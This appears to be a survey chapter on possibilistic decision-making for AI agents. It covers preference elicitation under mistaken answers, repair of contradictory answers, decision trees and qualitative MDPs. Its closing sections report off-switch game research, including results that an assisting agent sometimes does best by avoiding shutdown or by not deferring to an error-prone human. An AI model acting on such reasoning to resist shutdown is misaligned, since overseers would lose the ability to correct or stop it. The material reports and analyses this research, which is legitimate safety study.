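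More general theories remove some of these limits. In the statistician Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, the agent divides a total weight of 1 among sets of hypotheses instead of single ones. A possibility distribution is the special case in which the sets are nested. For options A to D, the weights are 0.4 on {h1}, 0.4 on {h1, h2} and 0.2 on all three, the same shares used to calculate the lower expectation. If the sets need not be nested, the assistant can put half the weight on {time} and half on {price, climate}, which represents the 25 trips out of 50 without guessing how the other half divides between price and climate. To express "at least as likely as", it needs general sets of probability distributions. Destercke points out that this generality makes computation harder, whereas the computation needed for possibilistic methods grows only in proportion to the size of the problem when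 the agent combines information by the minimum.

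## Learning preferences from answers that may be wrong

Low computational demands matter most when an agent has to learn about its principal one answer at a time. In preference elicitation, the agent asks the principal to compare two options, updates its preference hypotheses and asks again. Some answers will be wrong, because people lose concentration or aren't sure what they prefer. *Possibilistic preference elicitation by minimax regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) adapts a standard questioning method to tolerate such mistakes and tests it on simulated people.

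### Questions chosen by minimax regret

In the example, a customer chooses among four sandwiches. Each sandwich has marks from 0 to 10 for flavour and price, where 10 for price means very cheap. A preference hypothesis is a number w, the weight the customer gives to flavour, and price gets the remaining 1 − w. A sandwich's score is the weighted average of its marks. Duck, for instance, scores 9 if w is 0.9.

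| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Score at weight w | Largest regret | Rival that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w | 5 | Duck |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10w | 9 | Cheese |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | 5 | Cheese |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | Duck |

The regret of choosing x when y was available is the amount by which y outscores x. An option's largest regret is

MR(x) = the largest value, over all options y and hypotheses w, of score(y, w) − score(x, w)

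and minimax regret chooses the option for which this number is smallest. Before any questions, that is ham. The customer would regret it most if only flavour mattered to her, because duck would then score 10 and ham 7.

The agent chooses its questions with the current solution strategy, a common heuristic. It asks the customer to compare the recommended option with the rival that could cause the most regret, here ham with duck. Suppose her true weight w is 0.9. She answers "duck", and the agent infers that w is at least 0.7. Duck is then the best sandwich under every remaining hypothesis, so its largest regret is 0 and the agent can stop after one question.

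The same answer would be less useful under the pessimistic rule. Duck's worst score for weights from 0.7 to 1 is 7, and ham always scores 7, so the two would tie even though duck is better at every weight above 0.7. Minimax regret avoids this tie by comparing options within each hypothesis first. But it must then compare the sizes of score differences across hypotheses, as expected utility does.

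Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can also depend on a third. Suppose the agent knows only that w is at most 0.85. Ham's largest regret is 2 and cheese's is 2.9, so the agent recommends ham. If the duck sells out, cheese's largest regret falls to 1.8 while ham's stays at 2, so the agent switches to cheese, even though it would not have recommended the duck.

### One wrong answer

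Adam and Destercke then suppose that the customer, asked to compare fish with duck, mistakenly answers "fish". At her true weight of 0.9, duck scores 9 and fish 7.6. The agent concludes that w is at most 2/3, which excludes her true weight. Later answers can only remove more hypotheses, so the agent can never get back to 0.9.

If the agent keeps using the same heuristic, it now recommends cheese and asks her to compare it with ham. She correctly answers "ham", which leaves weights between 1/2 and 2/3. Ham's largest regret in that range is 0, so the agent stops, apparently certain of its recommendation. Her real regret is 2, because she would have scored duck at 9 and ham at 7.

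The agent cannot notice the error, because the heuristic only picks questions where either answer would fit some remaining hypothesis. Asking about ham and duck would have exposed the mistake, but ham beats duck at every weight below 0.7, so the agent treats the answer as known and doesn't ask.

### A confidence degree for each answer

In the possibilistic version, each answer has a confidence degree α between 0 and 1. The customer can supply α, perhaps in words, or the agent can spare her the effort by using one fixed value for every answer. As with the opinions about Nora, hypotheses that agree with the answer keep grade 1, and the others get 1 − α. With α = 1 this is the ordinary method, which Adam and Destercke call robust, and with α = 0 the answer has no effect.

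If the customer says with confidence 0.7 that she prefers fish to duck, weights above 2/3 get grade 0.3 instead of being ruled out. If she then says with confidence 0.9 that she prefers duck to ham, the agent can combine the two answers by taking the minimum of the grades or by multiplying them.

| Weight of flavour | Fish over duck (0.7) | Duck over ham (0.9) | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
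| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No weight fits both answers, so the highest grade is 0.3 and the degree of inconsistency is 0.7. The true weight is now among the most plausible ones.

The product requires numerical grades, while an order is enough for the minimum. But the product lowers a hypothesis's grade further each time an answer contradicts it, so the middle row has a lower product than the top row even though both have the same minimum.

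### Averaging regret over levels of plausibility

The agent can no longer compute one largest regret, because hypotheses now differ in plausibility. It therefore computes one for each level and averages them, much as it averaged worst cases to get a lower expectation. Let α₁ = 1 > α₂ > … > αₙ be the distinct grades, with αₙ₊₁ = 0. The averaged regret is

EMR(x) = the sum over i of (αᵢ − αᵢ₊₁) × MR(x), computed over the hypotheses with grade at least αᵢ

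After the mistaken preference for fish, stated with confidence 0.7, there are two levels.

| Sandwich | Largest regret for w up to 2/3 (share 0.7) | Largest regret for all w (share 0.3) | Averaged regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.67 | 5 | 1.97 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 2.30 |
| Fish | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duck | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent recommends cheese, as before, but chooses a different question. Averaging cheese's regret against each rival separately gives 1.73 for duck, 1.13 for fish and 1.07 for ham, so the agent asks about cheese and duck. The customer answers "duck", which fits weights above about 0.64. If this answer also has confidence 0.7, only weights from about 0.64 to 0.67 keep grade 1. The agent now recommends ham, and duck is again the rival with the largest averaged regret, so the agent asks about ham and duck, which the ordinary method would never have done. When the customer picks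 duck, no weight fits all three answers, and the degree of inconsistency rises to 0.7.

With the minimum, every weight now has grade 0.3, so the agent again can't tell the weights apart, which is another case of the drowning effect. With the product, weights from 0.64 to 0.67 and weights above 0.7 have grade 0.3, because only one answer contradicts each of them. All other weights have grade 0.09. The agent knows at least that either the first answer or the third is probably wrong.

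The averaged regret is misleading at this point. No hypothesis has a grade above 0.3, and Adam and Destercke count the regret at the empty levels above 0.3 as 0. With the minimum, ham's averaged regret is therefore 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, down from 3 before the first question, although the agent has learned nothing about which sandwich to buy. An agent should check the degree of inconsistency before relying on a low regret.

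Adam and Destercke prove that averaged regret never rises while the answers are consistent, and that it is never lower than the regret the ordinary method computes from the same answers. If all the answers are right, averaged regret is also an upper limit on the customer's real regret. A wrong answer can push her real regret above this limit before any contradiction appears. After her first answer, the averaged regret of cheese was 1.97, but her real regret would have been 9 − 5.4 = 3.6.

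The minimum is also very cautious. If every answer has confidence 0.7, no hypothesis's possibility falls below 0.3, so the averaged regret can't fall below 30% of its starting value, even after a hundred correct answers. The product has no such limit. In both versions, the agent stops when the averaged regret is low enough, when it has asked a set number of questions, or when the inconsistency exceeds a threshold.

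### Experiments with simulated people

Adam and Destercke ran 200 simulations. In each, a simulated person had 30 options to choose from, each scored at random between 0 and 1 on four criteria. The person's weights for the criteria came from a distribution that tends to put most of the weight on one or two of them.

When all the answers were correct, the averaged regret fell faster with higher confidence and faster with the product than with the minimum. A still harsher rule, which adds the grades, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, reduced the regret only slightly faster than the product did. Adam and Destercke used the product in the remaining experiments.

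In the main experiment, the simulated people answered correctly 70% of the time and chose at random the other 30%. A random choice between two options is right half the time, so about 15% of the answers were wrong. Each run ended after 15 questions, when the averaged regret reached 0, or as soon as the agent detected an inconsistency, which sometimes happened at the third question. The table shows how far the recommended option fell short of the person's true favourite.

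| Confidence in each answer | Mean real regret | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (robust method) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

With confidence 0.7, the mean regret was less than half the robust method's. The result doesn't depend on guessing the confidence exactly, since 0.5 did as well as 0.7. At 0.9 the advantage was smaller, and the interval overlaps with the robust method's. Destercke similarly found in 100 simulations that too little confidence slowed learning slightly and too much did limited damage.

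The robust method is a weak baseline because a single wrong answer can permanently distort its results. The possibilistic runs also stopped at the first contradiction, while the robust runs continued with more questions because the method can't detect contradictions. Stopping in time is a real benefit of detecting them, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from stopping and how much from the graded hypotheses. It also doesn't include a Bayesian method, the natural alternative for anyone who expects mistakes.

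The simulated mistakes are probably less harmful than real ones, because they occur independently and equally often on every question. Loïc Adam's PhD thesis, *Learning Preferences under Severe Uncertainty* (2024), mentions lack of focus and options that are too similar or too different as causes of uncertain answers. Mistakes between similar options tend to do little harm, but someone who misunderstands a criterion may give many wrong answers in the same direction. The simulations also don't test whether people can say how confident they are, because the agent used a fixed degree of confidence. Destercke acknowledges that the data are synthetic and lists validation with users among the open questions.

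Even if real people behaved like the simulated ones, the results would provide little evidence about the pessimistic rule, because averaged regret depends on numerical scores and grades. In the sandwich example, after the answer "fish over duck", an agent using averaged regret recommends cheese if its confidence in that answer is above 0.6 and ham if it is below. The pessimistic rule would recommend ham in both cases, because ham scores 7 at every weight, while cheese can score as low as 6.3 at fully plausible weights. The experiments therefore support keeping doubtful hypotheses at a reduced grade, but they don't test choosing by order alone.

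### Wrong answers or a wrong model

A contradiction can also mean that the agent has assumed the wrong kind of preference. Suppose the customer dislikes any sandwich with a serious weakness. Adam and Destercke represent this with an ordered weighted average, which assigns weights to the worst mark, the second-worst mark and so on, instead of to flavour and price. With weight 0.7 on the worse mark and 0.3 on the better one, fish scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 and duck scores 3.

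An agent that wrongly assumes an ordinary weighted average may not notice its mistake. This customer ranks ham first, then cheese, fish and duck. An ordinary average with weight 0.55 on flavour gives the same order, so no question about these four sandwiches can reveal that the model is wrong. The error would matter only when a new sandwich was added to the menu.

In a third experiment, the agent assumed that people used a weighted average, but the simulated people either answered at random or used an ordered weighted average. Inconsistency rose clearly for random answers and for people who put about 85% of the weight on an option's worst mark. It rose more slowly for people whose ordered averages were close to ordinary ones.

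If the agent multiplies grades and gives each answer confidence 0.7, a hypothesis that m answers contradict has grade 0.3 to the power m. The degree of inconsistency is therefore 0.7 if the best hypothesis has to treat one answer as a mistake, 0.91 for two, and 0.97 for three. A person who gets 15% of answers wrong makes about two mistakes in 15 questions, so a degree of 0.91 doesn't show that the model is wrong. The agent has to compare the degree of inconsistency with what it would expect from this person's error rate.

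Adam and Destercke (2023), in *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion*, tested models in which criteria interact, for example when a low price matters more if the flavour is also good. The agent, which wrongly assumed little or no interaction, detected an inconsistency in 8% of cases after 5 answers, 30% after 10 and 40% after 15. Adam and Destercke attribute the remaining cases to people whose preferences didn't involve complex interactions. But an agent that asks only five questions would miss most of the errors that fifteen reveal.

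Adam and Destercke's poster also reports that when the agent detected an error and switched between two models without interactions, which have the same number of parameters, the average shortfall fell from 0.103 to 0.00649. Switching to a model with interactions helped much less, reducing the shortfall from 0.0948 to 0.0678. They suggest that this model, which has twice as many parameters, adds too many to estimate, and that their way of choosing questions may not suit it. When the agent failed to detect that its model was wrong, the average shortfall was only 0.00866 in the interaction test and 0.0238 in the other, so the errors it missed mostly did little harm.

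The pattern of contradictions can help the agent tell the two causes apart. In *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation*, Adam and Destercke (2022) look at maximal coherent subsets, which are groups of answers that fit at least one common hypothesis but would no longer do so if any other answer were added. In the example with the ordered average, the weight of 0.7 falls on flavour for some sandwiches and on price for others, so the answers form two separate groups of about equal size, as if they came from two people, which points to a wrong model.

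Random mistakes produce a messier pattern. In a set of three right and three wrong answers, Adam and Destercke found four coherent subsets of similar size that shared many members. Each answer leaves a large region of weights possible, so a wrong answer is often consistent with several right ones. Adam and Destercke conclude that the agent can distinguish a systematic error in the model from random errors by the person, but will have difficulty identifying which answers were wrong.

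### Repairing contradictory answers

When the agent can't ask the principal again, it has to decide which answers to trust. *Handling inconsistency in (numerical) preferences using possibility theory* (Adam and Destercke, 2024) uses two repairs from logic and information fusion. The first assumes that at least ℓ of the k answers are right, without specifying which, and keeps every hypothesis that fits at least ℓ of them. The second keeps one maximal coherent subset of the answers and discards the rest.

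In the sandwich example, the customer said she preferred fish to duck, duck to cheese, and duck to ham. If two of these three answers are right, the weight is either between 0.64 and 0.67 or above 0.7. The coherent subsets are the first two answers and the last two. If she was surer of the third answer than of the first, the second repair keeps the last two answers and recommends duck, her true favourite.

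The table shows each method's average shortfall from the best option. Destercke reports that the repair results come from 100 simulations, each with a batch of 20 answers.

| Method | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Robust method with plain sets | 0.125 |
| Possibilistic method without repair | 0.0373 |
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| At least ℓ of k answers right | 0.130 |
| Most certain coherent subset | 0.0459 |
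| Best coherent subset | 0.00695 |

The last row is a limit that no agent can reach, since finding the best subset requires knowing the person's true preferences. Of the methods an agent could use, the possibilistic method without repair did best. Both repairs did worse, and the naive correction did worse than plain sets, which ignore the problem. Discarding answers loses information, and the agent may discard correct ones.

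Repair is more useful for diagnosis. Adam reports that the repairs showed which answers were wrong, or at least how many, but that drawing conclusions despite the inconsistency gave better recommendations. An agent could gain up to the difference between 0.0459 and 0.00695 from a better way of picking the subset. Finding all the subsets is hard in general, because k answers have 2ᵏ possible groups. It is easy when each answer defines an interval, and Adam and Destercke extend this to boxes in several dimensions, which they use to approximate the true regions.

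If the principal is available, the agent can ask her to do the repair. In a dialogue that Destercke sketches, the agent recommends one option over another with necessity 0.3, and the principal finds this implausible. The agent then names the two statements it relied on, which have certainty 0.8 and 0.3. She rejects the weaker statement and asserts its opposite with certainty 0.6, so the agent reverses its recommendation. Destercke says this work is only starting. One of its open questions is whether the agent should bring up its most plausible conclusions, to persuade, or its least plausible ones, to expose errors.

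### Drawing conclusions without a repair

An agent may also have to reason from contradictory statements without correcting them first. In *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l'inférence sur une base* (2025), Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues worked out how hard this is to compute when every statement is a linear inequality between weights.

In one example, a decision maker compares alternatives on three criteria with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. She says with certainty 0.9 that the first criterion matters at least as much as the second (w₁ ≥ w₂), and with certainty 0.8 that the third matters at least as much as the first (w₃ ≥ w₁). Alternative a has marks 10, 2 and 6, and alternative d has 4, 9 and 5, so a is at least as good as d when 6w₁ − 7w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0. Adding seven times the first inequality to the second gives this result. The agent can therefore infer, with the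 lower of the two certainties, 0.8, that a is at least as good as d for her, and can show her the sum as proof.

She then says, with certainty 0.7, that she prefers alternative c (marks 6, 6 and 4) to alternative b (marks 8, 3 and 7). No weights satisfy all three statements, and the degree of inconsistency is 0.7. Gaudillier and colleagues compare three ways to continue.

| Type of inference | Statements it uses | Conclusion about a and d |
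|---|---|---|
| Plain | All of them | Both "a over d" and "d over a" have certainty of at least 0.7 |
| Non-trivial | Only those with certainty above the degree of inconsistency | a over d, with certainty 0.8 |
| Safe | Any consistent subset | a over d with certainty 0.8, and d over a with certainty 0.7 |

Plain inference gives every claim some certainty, even absurd ones. Non-trivial inference avoids this but has its own drowning effect. Suppose the decision maker had also said, with certainty 0.6, that the third criterion matters no more than the other two together. This statement is consistent with her first two and has nothing to do with the contradiction, but the agent discards it because 0.6 is below 0.7.

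Safe inference would keep that statement. Its weakness is that different subsets can support opposite conclusions. Her second and third statements, without the first, imply that she prefers d to a. One could follow the subset whose weakest statement is strongest, which favours a by 0.8 to 0.7. Gaudillier and colleagues leave open how to decide.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can quickly check whether a set of such statements is consistent. The agent can therefore find the degree of inconsistency and carry out non-trivial inference in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of statements. Safe inference is NP-complete, and with every known algorithm the work may grow too fast to be practical as statements accumulate. The agent has to choose between losing harmless information and searching through many subsets.

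Gaudillier and colleagues also state that plain inference from contradictory statements is NP-hard, but they only sketch a proof, and the claim appears to be wrong. By their definition, a conclusion has certainty of at least α exactly when no set of weights satisfies every statement of certainty α or more while violating the conclusion. A single linear programme can check this, even when the statements contradict each other. This matters little in practice, because an agent has no use for a form of inference that supports every conclusion.

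### Optimistic questions and rival methods

Minimax regret is a pessimistic criterion because it judges each option by the hypothesis under which its regret is greatest. *Incremental elicitation of preferences: optimist or pessimist?* compares it with an optimistic counterpart for choosing recommendations and questions. The optimistic approach converges in the same way but gives weaker guarantees about the recommendation if the agent stops early. In the experiments, the better approach depended heavily on the setting. So an agent has no general reason to prefer pessimistic questions for speed, but it does have reason to prefer them if the principal may end the conversation at any moment.

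Elicitation can also tolerate errors without possibility theory. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024), the agent removes options that are not best under any weights, such as the fish sandwich, before it asks the first question. For each set of weights in a large random sample, it counts how many answers would be wrong if those weights were the true ones. It treats a set as plausible if its count is within a fixed distance of the lowest, and looks for an option that is best under all the plausible sets.

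The count separates true from false hypotheses quite reliably. Suppose the person gets 15% of answers wrong, and a false hypothesis disagrees with the true one on ten of the questions. By a formula that Escamocher and colleagues prove, the false hypothesis will have on average seven more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. They report that the method finds the preferred option with high accuracy, and they consider it fast enough for real-time use, but call both the Bayesian and the possibilistic methods computationally demanding.

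If every answer has the same confidence α and the agent multiplies grades, a hypothesis with m mistakes has grade (1 − α)^m. The possibilistic method then ranks hypotheses by their number of mistakes, so it is more useful than counting mistakes only when some answers deserve more confidence than others.

A Bayesian gets the same ranking. In *Incremental Preference Elicitation by Bayesian Updating of Optimality Polyhedra*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) use probabilities and choose by expected regret. Their method works with regions of weights in which one option is best. The sandwich example has three such regions, with cheese best below 0.5, ham from 0.5 to 0.7 and duck above 0.7. A Bayesian might start with an even spread of probability over the weights and expect 15% of answers to be wrong. Each answer that would be a mistake under a hypothesis then multiplies that hypothesis's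 probability by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, relative to a hypothesis with no mistakes. The possibilistic agent multiplies its grades by about the same factor when α is 0.82.

The Bayesian agent then rescales the numbers to add up to 1 and averages regret over all hypotheses, while the possibilistic agent leaves the numbers as they are and takes the largest regret at each level. Rescaling hides contradictions if the program keeps only the rescaled numbers. But when the agent has equal confidence in all answers, the degree of inconsistency depends only on how many answers must be wrong if the best hypothesis is true. A Bayesian program can store that count before rescaling and detect the same contradictions.

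## Asking first and acting in several steps

Elicitation methods use regret to choose questions, so they don't show whether an agent following the pessimistic rule has any reason to ask. To find out, the agent has to work out in advance how each possible answer would change its grades and its choice.

### How an answer changes the grades

Suppose the agent again faces options A to D, with plausibilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for h1, h2 and h3. Before choosing, it can ask the principal whether h1 is true. Asking carries no penalty, and the agent trusts the answer completely.

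Revising the grades after learning that a claim E is true is called conditioning. On an ordinal scale, the revised grade π(h | E) of a hypothesis h is

- 1 if h makes E true and no hypothesis that makes E true is more plausible
- π(h), as before, if h makes E true but some other such hypothesis is more plausible
- 0 if h makes E false

The answer "yes" leaves h1 at 1 and lowers h2 and h3 to 0. The answer "no" rules out h1, raises h2 from 0.6 to 1 because it is the most plausible hypothesis left, and leaves h3 at 0.2. If h2 and h3 instead had probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05, Bayes's rule would raise both in proportion, to 0.83 and 0.17.

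The ordinal formula comes from requiring the possibility of "E and F" to be the smaller of Π(E) and Π(F | E), whereas Bayes's rule uses a product. Sabbadin (2013), in *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, points out that this requirement has more than one solution. After "no", for example, any grade from 0.6 to 1 for h2 would satisfy it. The usual choice is the highest, in line with the principle of least commitment.

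### What a free question is worth

The answers change the pessimistic scores as follows.

| Option | Score before asking | Score after "yes" | Score after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent scores the question by applying the pessimistic rule to the two possible answers, treating each as a hypothesis. The satisfaction level for an answer is the best score the agent could reach after receiving it. The floor is 0 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no".

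If only A, B and C are available, the agent would choose A after "yes" and B after "no". Asking therefore scores 0.6, the smaller of 1 and 0.6, which is the same as B scores without the question. If D is also available, the agent would choose it after "no", and asking scores 0.8.

| Options available | Pessimistic score, not asking | Pessimistic score, asking | Expected utility, not asking | Expected utility, asking |
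|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The expected utilities use probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If it did not ask, an agent that maximises expected utility would book A. The answer lets it avoid A under h2 and h3, and each improvement raises the expected utility in proportion to its probability.

The pessimistic agent would book B without asking. B's weak points are h1 and h2, where its level is 0.6. Asking would let the agent switch to A under h1, but without D it has nothing better than B under h2. The score is a minimum, so it rises only if the agent can improve on every weak point. This is the drowning effect again, and it makes a question look worthless even though the answer could turn a tolerable result into a perfect one.

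Lexicographic refinement restores the value of asking. The plan "A after yes, B after no" gives levels of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 under the three hypotheses, while B alone gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The plan is better under h1 and equal under the other two, so every Pareto-efficient refinement ranks it higher. Breaking ties with the optimistic score also works here, but it would not favor asking a question that helped only under a barely plausible hypothesis.

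The refined rule does not measure how much trouble a question is worth. An expected-utility agent would accept a question that lowers utility by no more than 0.12 without D, or 0.17 with it. A pessimistic agent has to represent the trouble as a lower satisfaction level. If the trouble of answering lowers every result by one step, from 1 to 0.8 and so on, asking scores 0.4 without D, and the agent books B without asking. With D, asking scores 0.6, which ties with B.

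A free question can never lower the best plan's pessimistic score, because the agent may ignore the answer. As noted earlier, B's own score would fall if h3 were true, but this doesn't count against asking, because that answer has a floor of 0.8. Some other cautious rules lack this guarantee. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, a 2014 analysis of minimax rules, describes an agent that holds a set of probability distributions, revises all of them after an observation, and then guards against the worst. This agent would be willing to pay not to receive the information.

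Economists know that maximin has the milder fault, indifference to information. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a planner who can replace an existing policy with a new one after seeing data. Under maximin, the planner typically keeps the existing policy whatever the data, a concern that goes back to Savage in 1951. The problem is less pressing for minimax regret. With options A, B and C, for example, asking about h1 lowers the smallest achievable regret from 0.4 to 0.

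### Working backwards through a tree

Asking and then booking is a two-step decision. A decision tree represents longer sequences. At its decision nodes the agent picks an action, at its chance nodes one of several things happens, and its leaves carry satisfaction levels. In a possibilistic decision tree, each branch leaving a chance node has a grade of plausibility, given everything that happened earlier on the path. A strategy specifies an action for every decision node the agent might reach.

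Comparing all strategies quickly becomes impractical. With five decisions in a row, two actions at each, and two possible results of each action, the tree has 341 decision nodes and more than two billion strategies. The agent can instead start with the last decisions, replace each with the value of its best action, and work back to the root. This way, it examines each of the tree's 2,046 branches only once.

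This shortcut is valid only if the best way to continue from a node does not depend on the rest of the tree. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, state the condition for lotteries, under the name weak monotonicity:

if L ≽ M, then (λ/L, μ/K) ≽ (λ/M, μ/K)

Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not reverse their order. The pessimistic rule satisfies this condition because raising the score of one part of a mixture never lowers the mixture's score. But mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie, so the agent may not find every optimal strategy by working backwards, as Sabbadin notes.

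In the example with A, B and C, the strategy "ask, then book B whatever the answer" scores 0.6 and is therefore optimal. The backward method never returns this strategy, because it picks A after "yes". This is a good result, because it means that a pessimistic agent that has already asked will use the answer sensibly, even though it saw no benefit in asking.

The lower expectation, which averages an option's worst cases over the levels of plausibility, violates weak monotonicity. Fargier and colleagues give this example, in which each entry is the possibility of a result with the given utility.

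| Lottery | Utility 0 | Utility 0.5 | Utility 0.51 | Utility 1 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.653 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.650 |
| L mixed with K | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.653 |
| M mixed with K | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0.675 |

K almost certainly gives the best result, and the mixture leads to K with possibility 1 and to L or M with possibility 0.55. Capping at 0.55 lowers the possibility of M's middling result from 0.6 but leaves L's at 0.5, so M now ranks above L. An agent that chose L at a late node could therefore end up with a worse strategy overall.

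Fargier and colleagues use weak monotonicity to sort decision rules by how hard it is to find a best strategy.

| Rule | Finding a best strategy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Polynomial time |
| Pessimistic and optimistic rules | Polynomial time |
| Two-part utility | Polynomial time |
| Lifting rule, with possibility or necessity | Polynomial time |
| Order-of-magnitude expected utility | Polynomial time |
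| Lower and upper expectation | NP-hard |

The backward method finds one best strategy, but listing them all would be hard because ties under the lifting rule are not transitive. Order-of-magnitude expected utility records probabilities and utilities only as powers of a very small number, so an unlikely large benefit can count as much as a certain small one.

The two expectations are hard to use because they mix grades of possibility, which are combined along the tree by taking the minimum, with utilities, which the agent adds up. In a large tree, an agent that wants a finer comparison than the pessimistic score may therefore do better with lexicographic refinement, which Ben Amor and colleagues also computed by working backwards through the tree.

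These methods treat a tree as equivalent to a one-step lottery over its final results. Weng objects that this discards information. Suppose a plan normally ends in the best result, but has a possibility of 0.1 of leading to a second stage, where the best result is fully possible and the worst has possibility 0.5. Reduced to one step, the plan has a possibility of 0.1 of ending in the worst result. It then looks the same as a plan that can lead directly to the worst result with possibility 0.1, even though an agent following the first plan would still have good prospects at the second stage. Weng considers this difference important when uncertainty resolves in stages.

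### Planning without a fixed end

A tree must have a last step. Markov decision processes can go on indefinitely, and describe an agent whose next state depends only on its present state and its action. Sabbadin's possibilistic version replaces the probabilities of the next state with plausibilities. The agent first gives each state s a value V(s) equal to its satisfaction level. It then repeatedly replaces V(s) by

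the largest value, over all actions, of the smallest max(1 − π(s′ | s, action), V(s′)) over all next states s′

until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the values come from a finite scale and never fall. For this, one of the actions must be to stay put. Among the strategies with the highest score, the method finds those that guarantee the shortest route to a goal.

In Sabbadin's example, a robot should reach the corner square of a room. The corner has level 1, the two squares next to it have level 0.5 and all others have 0. A move succeeds with plausibility 1 but may take the robot to a neighbouring square instead. In a harder version, the robot doesn't know where it is and sees only the walls around its own square, so it has to plan by treating each of its possible beliefs as a state. The best strategy still has a pessimistic score of 1 from the corner and 0.8 from any other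 start.

With probabilities, even a small problem of this kind has infinitely many possible beliefs. A finite scale of plausibility allows only finitely many, which Sabbadin considers an advantage of the possibilistic version. If the hidden state were the principal's preferences instead of a position, three hypotheses and six grades of plausibility would allow 91 possible beliefs. Ten hypotheses would allow about 51 million, so an agent could plan its questions this way only if it considered only a few hypotheses or could reach few of those beliefs.

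Researchers disagree about how cautious such a planner should be. Sabbadin prefers the pessimistic rule because it can guarantee that the agent doesn't end in a totally unsatisfactory state. *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (2013) uses the optimistic rule, following advice for problems where the agent can't get stuck in a bad state. An assistant that buys non-refundable tickets can get stuck, so that advice doesn't apply to it. Sabbadin's robot also doesn't show how well either rule would work with a human operator, whose wishes and mistakes the agent would also have to model.

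### Reasons to defer

An agent can also propose an action and let the principal decide. AI researchers study this choice because a system that is sure of its goal may resist correction. In an assistance game, the agent's sole aim is to maximise the principal's utility, which only the principal knows.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to approve it or switch the robot off. Acting has utility U for the human, which the robot does not know, and switching off has utility 0. A rational human approves the plan exactly when U is positive. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting gains

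E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expectation under the robot's probabilities. This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

Suppose the agent proposes option A, and C is what happens if it does nothing. Booking A at once has an expected utility of 0.75, and doing nothing has 0.40. If the agent defers, the principal picks A under h1 and C otherwise, which gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.82, a gain of 0.07 over booking A at once. If the three hypotheses were equally likely, the gain from deferring would be 0.20, so the agent has a stronger reason to leave the choice to the principal when it is less certain what she wants.

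The argument depends on her choosing well. If the agent thought her decision was random and unrelated to her wishes, deferring would never be better than acting or doing nothing, whichever is better. If she picks the wrong option with the same probability in every case, and that probability exceeds one in seven, the agent does better by booking A without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

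Neth (2025) raises a further objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, arguing that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it without being certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) raises another by considering cases where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. Even if the human is perfectly rational, an agent assisting her then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it knows something she doesn't. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages never makes the outcome worse on average, but it can make the agent defer less.

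### Uncertainty, incomplete preferences and shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reformulate the argument as a signalling game. The principal sends the agent a set of comparisons between options. The agent uses them to learn a probability distribution over her possible utility functions, then compares a new option with the status quo. It can implement the new option, keep the status quo or defer to the principal, who may make random errors when she chooses. Benavoli and colleagues prove under what conditions deferring is best.

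| Principal | Agent certain of her utilities | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | Deferring equals the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty |

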